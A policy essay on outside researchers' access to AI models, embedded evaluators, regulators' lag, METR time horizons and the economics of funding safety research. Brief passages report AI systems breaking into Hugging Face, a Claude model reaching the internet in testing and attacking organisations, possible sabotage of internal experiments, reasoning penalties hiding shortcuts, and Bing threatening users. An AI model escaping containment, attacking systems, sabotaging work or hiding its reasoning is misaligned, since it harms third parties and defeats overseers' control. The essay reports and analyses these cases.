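Research that depends on running a model is getting much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For some tests the cost has fallen even faster. The cost of reaching 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. At those prices, 10,000 answers would have cost a research team $3,000 at the beginning and $4 at the end.

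These savings apply to a fixed level of ability, so a team that wants to study the newest model still pays whatever its developer charges. The savings also don't help much with a trial like Bean's, where the main expenses are participants, doctors and staff.

Open-weight models have also come close to the frontier. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best one, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

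A few months hardly matter to academics whose studies take a year or two. Hardware may be the bigger obstacle. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3.1's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so just loading the model takes at least nine of them. The typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues had four GPUs. Renting 16 H100s at $1.50 to $3 an hour each costs roughly $600 to $1,200 a day. Many doctoral students can't afford that, but a modest grant would easily cover it. No ordinary grant could pay for training a frontier model.

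Open weights give outside researchers most of the access they need to study how language models work in general. Emergent misalignment appeared in models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a remedy that works on one may well help with the others. Open weights help much less with questions about a particular product. Each company trains its own model and adds its own safeguards, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may score almost as well as a closed rival and still respond quite differently to a suicidal teenager.

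Outsiders also depend on companies to keep releasing model weights. Besiroglu and colleagues note that companies can steer what academics study by choosing which models to release. For example, a company that released only its coding models would get free research on code but very little on AI companionship.

### What stays closed

The estimate that open-weight models lag closed models by three to seven months covers only closed models that people can already use, not those that companies are still testing or have decided not to sell. OpenAI has described what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled in September 2026, but outsiders can't examine the model because it never went on sale.

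Outside researchers also can't see how companies use their own models. A developer may let a new model write code and run experiments for months before any customer sees it. If the model sabotages an experiment or speeds up the development of its successor, the evidence is in the company's internal records.

Usage data are closed for a different reason. Much of what people type into a chatbot is private. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* gives some idea of what outsiders are missing. It analysed 116,890 completed sessions from 28 weeks of 2025 on Symptomate, a free symptom checker that is simpler than a chatbot. The logs, with names removed, contained each user's age, sex and symptoms, the level of care the tool recommended, and what the user intended to do next. Researchers with similar records from ChatGPT could find out which patients ask about chest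 pain at night and what advice they receive.

### A safe harbour for testers

Some research needs no new access, only protection for the people who do it. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is what red teams do. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that these terms can determine what research is permitted and when a company may suspend an account. Suspension is a realistic threat, since in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers.

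In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. The rules would resemble those in software security, where a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing. Because a company may struggle to tell a researcher from an attacker, they suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet the testers, or that suspended researchers could appeal.

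This remedy costs taxpayers almost nothing, and any company could adopt it right away. But it only makes existing access safer to use. A protected researcher still can't see activations or logs, and a company's promise can't bind a public prosecutor or another company. Someone also has to decide what counts as good faith, and if that is the developer, researchers have less reason to rely on the promise the more their findings would embarrass the company.

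### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further by letting researchers who study systemic risks apply to a national regulator for non-public data that a company would rather not share. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the company, so the company does not choose who studies it. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

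A company can object that a request would endanger security or expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to supply the information, and the regulator decides. This gives researchers more independence than the academics in Meta's election study had.

For research on language models, the main limit of the EU's Digital Services Act is its scope. Article 40 covers a chatbot only if the chatbot, or a service built into it, counts as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, it gives researchers access to data but not to a model's parameters. The EU's AI Act lets officials inspect general-purpose models but does not give academics that right. Enforcement is also slow. The European Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A language model under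 study would probably have been off the market by then.

### Access by invitation

Several developers offer selected researchers free API credits or early access to models. Credits help researchers with small budgets, but they allow more queries rather than deeper access, and the company decides who gets them.

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend structured access, in which outsiders can run approved experiments on a model that stays on the developer's servers. A researcher could submit a program that records certain activations and receive the measurements without holding the parameters. Structured access would have let outsiders look for the toxic character in GPT-4o. The developer's engineers would need time to set up and supervise this access, and a public grant could help cover the cost.

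### Evaluators inside companies

A newer proposal is to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested this in September 2026, and that November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made it one of five principles for American legislation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release, question staff and report incidents. This would let outsiders examine unreleased models and internal use more directly than any other remedy would.

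Anthropic began trying this in October, when it gave six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

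The results so far are encouraging in one respect, because METR did not simply endorse its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the part of the company's August report on the danger that AI might automate AI research. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

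A second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows both the value and the limits of inside access. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding as progress roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have reached this conclusion from published benchmarks. But METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, although another expert might have interpreted the same records differently.

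A second team with the same access could check the first team's findings. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly says in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Independence is harder to ensure when a company chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which is a sensible minimum. Its other large partner is the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

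Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. Legislation could answer part of this objection by letting a public body appoint the evaluators, but it may not pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Without a law, a company can stop working with outside evaluators when their findings become inconvenient, and companies with more to hide never have to start.

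### Security, privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to refuse some requests for access. The strongest is security, because a thief who copies a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back. Every additional person with access to the parameters increases the risk of theft. Fine-tuning access is also risky, because the service that let Betley and colleagues discover emergent misalignment could help someone make a model misbehave on purpose.

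Very little safety research requires a copy of a closed model. Testers can work through an API, structured access can keep the parameters on the company's servers, and embedded evaluators can use company laptops under the same controls as employees. When a finding would help attackers, researchers can delay publishing the details until the company has fixed the flaw. It is therefore hard for a company to justify refusing all access on security grounds, though it can often justify withholding the parameters.

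Protecting privacy requires different precautions. Governments already let researchers study tax, health and employment records without exposing individuals, and the Danish study of chatbots and earnings depended on such records. Researchers typically analyse records without names in a secure system and take out only summary results. Conversations are harder to anonymise than payroll records because a user may mention an employer, a village and a rare disease in one message. Automated summaries such as those from Anthropic's Clio reduce the risk but may leave out the unusual cases that safety researchers most want to find. For those cases, researchers could ask users to donate their conversations, or trained staff could read a small sample under strict confidentiality.

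Trade secrecy is the hardest objection to judge, because a company can use it to protect either an invention or its reputation. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is credible for a study of how fast Anthropic's research is advancing, where the evidence and the secrets are largely the same. It would be much less credible for a study of how often a medical chatbot misses a heart attack, because competitors can't learn how to build a chatbot from its error rate.

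Outsiders can't tell whether a redaction is justified or just convenient for the company without seeing the redacted material. METR's right to comment on redactions helps, and Article 40 goes further by letting a regulator rule on a company's objection. A regulator can do that well only if it employs people who understand the evidence.

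## Are policymakers behind, and would more evidence help them?

Policymakers are behind the companies, but "lag" can mean a delay in finding out what a model can do, in employing people who can judge that information, or in passing or enforcing a rule. Research grants mainly shorten the first delay. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have each been quicker at some of these steps than at others.

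### Finding out what models can do

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent both companies requests for information, partly to find out whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. It was still assessing their replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

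The companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced models, considered those documents insufficient.

European officials knew in general terms what AI could do. In July, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI could create hacking tools within minutes or hours. But officials lacked detail about particular models, and they often got it when developers offered access. For example, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills.

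After President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring developers to report on their models and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warned the next month that the revocation might stall the proposal permanently.

The British government probably learns soonest of the three, because its AI Security Institute tests some models before release. But the institute needs the developers' agreement, and the public does not always learn which models it has tested, as with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

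### Having people who can judge it

In 2026, before the AI Office gained its full powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fully enforce them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would also rely on a panel of independent experts to warn about dangerous models during that year.

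The Commission announced the panel's 60 members late, on 1 June 2026, when only two months of the gap remained (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most of them work in academia, and they serve for two years. On 9 October they held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

Very few new AI PhDs in the United States go into government. But governments can also hire experienced engineers, and many people without an AI doctorate can run good tests. The UK set up a technical team inside government in 2023, before it had any law for the team to enforce.

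### Passing and enforcing rules

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, almost 26 months later. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) now lets the European Commission demand access to a model's parameters, its source code and the computers that host it. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch the testers. If a risk is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

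The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, which could make it harder to appoint evaluators who recently worked for one. Experts must also protect companies' secrets, so their findings may help officials without becoming available to other researchers.

It is unclear whether these powers cover the incidents of summer 2026. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. They expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. More research on language models will not resolve this dispute, because it is about the wording of the law.

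A lack of evidence was not the main obstacle in Washington either. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI immediately after taking office, too soon for any study published that month to have prompted the decision. In the UK, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* found in February 2025 that regulation still had no basis in statute. The British government had already started testing models by then. The EU, by contrast, adopted rules before it had many testers.

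### What a time horizon measures

Delays in learning about AI models matter more when the models improve faster. METR, the non-profit evaluator, measures the pace of improvement by giving models tasks that it has also timed people doing. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

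METR estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the time horizon and β controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model will also not necessarily succeed half the time on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had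 mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also depends on how much reliability a user needs. If a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and β is 0.8, an illustrative value, its chance of success is 80% on tasks of about 4.8 hours and 99% on tasks of about five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately, but most hospitals would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

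### Eighteen months from grant to publication

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

A university team that receives a grant today to study what the best model can do might spend three months hiring, nine months running experiments and six months getting the paper through peer review. If the best model's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in those 18 months. The paper will then describe a model with a horizon of 27 hours when the best model has a horizon of 864 hours, or about five months of full-time human work.

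The answer depends on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 165 days for models released since 2023, using the original set of tasks. That would mean a tenfold rise in 18 months. With a larger set of tasks, the estimate was about 131 days, which would mean an 18-fold rise. The delay is a serious problem on either estimate.

The doubling time also seems fairly robust to errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Policymakers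 can therefore trust the trend more than the exact figure of 27 hours.

### Why models do not become 32 times more capable

A horizon 32 times longer means that, on this kind of test, a model can complete tasks that take people 32 times as long, at the same success rate. This is not a 32-fold increase on any general scale of capability. A task that takes twice as long may be only slightly harder, or it may need an idea that the shorter task did not.

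Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects comparisons with older models, because the best models now have horizons well past 30 minutes.

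METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers, and cautioned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

Models' judgment is improving too, but from a lower level. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models' designs were still "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

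The gap may be large in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The inferred horizons are not METR's direct measurements, so the comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. It does suggest that a minister should not expect a model with a 27-hour horizon to do three days of a civil servant's work.

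Even a 33-fold gap would not give governments much time. It equals about five doublings, so if performance at work improved at the rate of METR's trend, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than that, so the wait could be considerably longer.

### Which findings age and which last

A finding that a model can't do something dangerous usually goes out of date sooner than a finding that it can, because the next model may be more capable. If one public model can help a novice break into a company's network, later models probably can too, unless their developers add a safeguard or remove the ability. Officials should therefore recheck reassuring findings sooner than warnings.

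Exact scores quickly become outdated, and so do the tests that produce them. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Replacing them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over $1 million. With 864-hour tasks, the same exercise would take 27 times as long.

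Findings about causes tend to last. Penalizing a model's written reasoning can hide its shortcuts, as happened in Google's training run. That finding will remain useful after the model is obsolete, as long as developers train models in a similar way. Findings about people can also outlast the technology. The chatbots in Andrew Bean's medical trial are out of date, but patients will still leave out symptoms when they talk to newer ones. Researchers have to check whether the newer chatbots ask for the missing details.

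Records of life before a change stay useful longer than any other evidence, and nobody can collect them afterwards. A survey of how children do their homework in 2026 will be valuable in 2036 even if no child still uses a 2026 chatbot.

A funder can therefore use long grants to study causes, people and baselines, and a permanent testing team to score models. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. At the current pace, a two-week delay puts results about a tenth of a doubling behind. Even METR can't test every model. After its May 2026 update, it still had no published horizons for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

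### The evidence dilemma

With faster research, officials would still face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. Rules made early may prove useless or unnecessary, but people may be harmed while a government waits for proof.

Whether a government should regulate now or wait for more evidence depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be and how much the rule would cost. In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 20% chance that companion chatbots are causing serious harm, which would cost society €50 million a month. A rule that would prevent the harm costs €6 million a month whether or not the harm is real. The expected harm without the rule is 20% of €50 million, or €10 million a month, so the government should act now and study the problem at the same time. If the chance were only 5%, the expected harm would be €2.5 million a month and waiting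 would be better. At 12%, the expected harm equals the cost of the rule.

Faster research reduces the cost of both waiting and adopting the rule now. If there is a 5% chance that the rule is needed, waiting 18 months for a study means €45 million in expected harm, while waiting six months means €15 million. If the chance is 20%, the government pays €108 million for 18 months of the rule and has an 80% chance of learning that it was unnecessary. A six-month study would reduce that cost to €36 million.

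The example assumes that a government will repeal a rule if the study finds no harm. In practice, the rule may become hard to repeal unless lawmakers set it to expire after a fixed time.

It is also hard to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. By the usual 95% standard, those nine flights could not exclude a failure rate as high as 28%. For a risk of this kind, officials have to rely on theory, near misses and tests of whether a model could cause the harm, and they will often disagree about the resulting estimate.

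### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* in February 2025 because they thought calls for evidence were being used to postpone regulation. They criticized a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy". They also criticized California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence.

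Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased. Researchers find it easier to test whether a model makes openly racist statements than whether it subtly treats groups differently, so they know more about the first. Companies also choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. If a government demands strong proof before it acts, it will neglect the harms that are hardest to measure and those that companies don't disclose.

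They add that industries have exploited this before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the U.S. Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Fossil fuel interests later used similar arguments about the climate. These cases give good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but they do not show that every demand for evidence is an excuse. Some predictions about AI have little evidence behind them, and a government that acts on a wrong one may waste money that could have prevented a better-documented harm.

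Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation, which they compare to requiring nutrition facts on food packaging, governs how developers go about their work. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing information.

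They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, incident reporting, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. They check which ones governments had adopted by February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Adopted | Partly adopted | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
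| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one measure, a government institute for AI. The count covers national measures and is almost two years old. It also weights every measure equally, so the EU's nine measures do not mean it is nine times as well informed as the UK.

Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the work their proposals would require. They call the downside of registering large models practically negligible, which is plausible for a short form. But an independent risk assessment, which is also on their list, can take skilled people months. Officials also have to read the paperwork, and an AI Office with 40 safety staff has limited time for that.

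### Where the two sides agree

In July 2025, Bommasani and 19 colleagues published an article in *Science* that brought the two sides closer. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, and themselves cited the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as examples. They argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as use it. They also listed several authors' ties to companies, after Casper and colleagues had criticised the 2024 article for omitting them.

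Both groups now want governments to require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also support outside testing before release, monitoring afterwards and protection for independent researchers. Bommasani and colleagues especially emphasize public disclosure, because journalists, academics and citizens often find harms before officials do. EU law so far requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but they give other documentation to authorities or to businesses that build on their models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

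Disclosure is easier to agree on because it is useful whoever turns out to be right about the risk. Suppose a reporting rule in the chatbot example costs €0.5 million a month and lets researchers finish their study in six months instead of 18. Even at a 5% chance of harm, the government would spend €3 million to avoid €30 million in expected harm. If the chatbots prove harmless, their makers also escape a stricter rule sooner.

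California has moved in this direction. In September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill, Governor Newsom signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

A duty to disclose can backfire if it covers only what a company already knows. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A company that must publish any risk assessments it does, but isn't required to do them, has a reason to do fewer. Casper and colleagues would therefore require the assessments too, and let courts compare a company's records with those of its competitors.

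The two sides still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model. Bommasani and colleagues want research to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as a search engine. This focus stops regulators from blaming AI for old problems. But marginal risk is difficult to measure for an unreleased model, and Casper and colleagues point out that an investor has already used uncertainty about it to argue for delaying new rules.

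Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that governments decide in advance how they will respond to particular findings, as they do in disaster planning. For example, a legislature could agree that if an independent team shows that a model can break into hospital networks unaided, the developer must restrict access until it fixes the problem. Lawmakers would argue about the threshold before they knew which company it would affect. The testers could report within weeks, and officials would already have the authority to act.

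## Should the public pay for this evidence?

The case for public funding is strong for safety findings that are widely useful but hard to sell. It is much weaker for routine tests of a single product, because a government can make the developer pay for those. The economic argument has three premises: safety findings are a public good, developers do not bear all the harm their models cause, and regulators need evidence from sources they do not regulate. Each premise holds only for some kinds of evidence.

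### Are safety findings a public good?

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that its producer cannot easily withhold from those who don't pay. Markets tend to supply too few public goods. The discovery of emergent misalignment is a good example of one, because Jan Betley and colleagues did the experiments and every company that fine-tunes a model can now use the result without paying them.

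*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the same argument about benchmarks for frontier models. A benchmark's developer pays its whole cost but receives only a fraction of its value (α in the paper). Suppose, for illustration, that a benchmark is worth £50 million to everyone who relies on it, costs £8 million to write, and has an α of 0.1. The developer would receive only £5 million, so nobody will write it, even though society would make a net gain of £42 million. The problem grows as models improve, because harder questions cost more to write.

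Benchmarks don't perfectly fit the definition of a public good, though. Developers can train on published questions, so a public test becomes less informative with use. An evaluator who keeps the questions secret can charge for each test, as an exam board does, and may not need a grant.

The premise also fails for a finding that helps only one company. A company that works out why its chatbot forgets a patient's age can recover the cost of that work through sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes such incremental work from primary research, which has high upfront costs and also benefits others. It argues that the market probably supplies too little exploratory safety research, but leaves open how much of each kind AI safety will need.

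### Do developers bear the harm?

Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a neighbour, the neighbour suffers most of the harm. She is not the developer's customer, so she can't punish it by switching to a competitor.

The incentive also depends on a company's place in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may spend less than the profit-maximising amount, because it receives only part of the benefit its safety work creates for everyone else.

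This premise would be false if courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, or if the harm fell on customers who could recognise it and switch to a safer product. Courts can't make a developer pay for harm that nobody has traced to its model, and tracing harm often takes research. A company also can't pay damages larger than its assets, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

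Even where the premise is true, it shows that developers spend too little on safety, but not that taxpayers should make up the difference. It supports a liability law or a tax at least as well as it supports a grant.

### Do regulators need other sources?

A regulator that gets all its evidence from the companies it regulates can't easily tell whether a company is careful or just persuasive. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026) lists independent verification of safety claims and legal powers of access to models among ten gaps in British policy. Universities don't automatically provide independent verification, because companies may fund their research too. Brookings published one of the main arguments for academics as a counterweight to industry, and the MIT project behind it lists Microsoft, IBM and Accenture among its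 funders, alongside the US National Science Foundation.

Regulators could manage with fewer independent sources if they could check company evidence themselves. Drug regulators mostly base their decisions on trials that manufacturers paid for, but they can demand the underlying data and inspect the trial sites. The European Commission now has comparable legal powers over general-purpose AI models. With enough staff to use them, it would need fewer outside studies of particular products, but it would still need someone to look for harms that neither it nor the companies had thought of.

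### What one study is worth

Suppose a government is considering a £100 million safeguard that would fully prevent a £1 billion harm, and there is a 20% chance that the harm is real. (All the figures are invented.) Doing nothing has an expected cost of £200 million, so without research the best choice is to buy the safeguard.

If a study could establish for certain whether the harm was real, the government would buy the safeguard only if it was needed. It would have a 20% chance of spending £100 million, for an expected cost of £20 million. The study is therefore worth up to £80 million, all of which comes from the 80% chance of learning that the safeguard is unnecessary.

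Real studies make mistakes. Suppose the study gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the harm is real. It will then report a harm in 26% of cases, and buying the safeguard in those cases adds £26 million to the expected cost. It will miss a real harm in another 2% of cases, which adds £20 million. The total expected cost is £46 million, so the study is worth £54 million.

| Chance that the study is right | Expected cost with the study | Value to one country | Value to ten countries |
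|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £20 million | £80 million | £800 million |
| 90% | £46 million | £54 million | £540 million |
| 80% | £72 million | £28 million | £280 million |
| 69% | £100 million | about zero | about zero |

At 69%, the chance of harm is still about 10% after a reassuring result, so the government might as well buy the safeguard anyway. The study therefore has no value here, because it can't change the decision.

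The direction of the errors matters too. A study that detects every real harm but raises a false alarm in half the cases where there is none is worth £40 million. A study that never raises a false alarm but misses half of all real harms is worth nothing, because the chance of harm after a reassuring result is still 11%, high enough that the government would buy the safeguard anyway. In this example, a bias toward reassurance, which one would expect from a developer, therefore does more damage than an equal bias toward alarm. If the initial chance of harm were only 5%, the bias toward alarm would do more damage. The government would not buy the safeguard without research, and only the study without false alarms could change that decision.

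The last column of the table assumes that ten countries face the same decision. A perfect study that cost £120 million would be too expensive for any one of them, but each would pay only £12 million if they split the cost equally. The total value is smaller if the harm differs between countries, as it would for a chatbot that fails mainly in one language. Each country also has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

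The same study would be worth much less to a developer. Suppose the developer has to buy the safeguard itself and expects to bear 15% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost sales. Without research, its expected loss is £30 million, which is less than the safeguard's £100 million price, so it would not buy. If it knew the harm was real, it would face a loss of £150 million and would buy. Perfect knowledge would therefore reduce its expected cost from £30 million to £20 million, making the study worth £10 million to the developer, compared with £80 million to the country. A developer that expected to bear less than 10% of the harm would never buy the safeguard, so it would have no financial reason to commission the study.

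### How large should the budget be?

The largest estimates come from economists who study the risk of human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives a simple rule. If *s* is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, then at the best level of spending

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01. The risk is 1%, and the remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives a best budget of 0.018, or roughly 1.8% of national income. In Jones's more detailed simulations, the best budget averages above 8%, even with no value placed on future generations. It is zero in some of them, mostly because the risk is low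 and spending does little to reduce it.

Effectiveness is the least certain number in this calculation because nobody has measured it. If it were 0.001, the rule would give about 0.18%, which is still roughly $150 a year for each American, or $50 billion a year in total. That money would have to cover every way of reducing the risk, not just research.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even using one of the lowest expert estimates of it. The paper compares this with an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and concludes that underinvestment is "colossal". But the 10% figure assumes that the spending removes the risk completely, which research funding can't guarantee, and a share of consumption can't be compared with a share of publications. Both papers give good reason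 to think that the right budget is far above today's, but neither establishes how much a government should spend on grants.

### Objections to public funding

Companies have many of the best researchers and strong reasons to avoid accidents. Even without a subsidy, a developer will look for faults that drive customers away, and it knows more than any outsider about how it trained the model. Public money spent on finding such faults would probably be wasted. But this incentive covers only harms that cost the developer money. OpenAI itself writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can ensure that advanced AI is safe, and commits $7.5 million to outside research.

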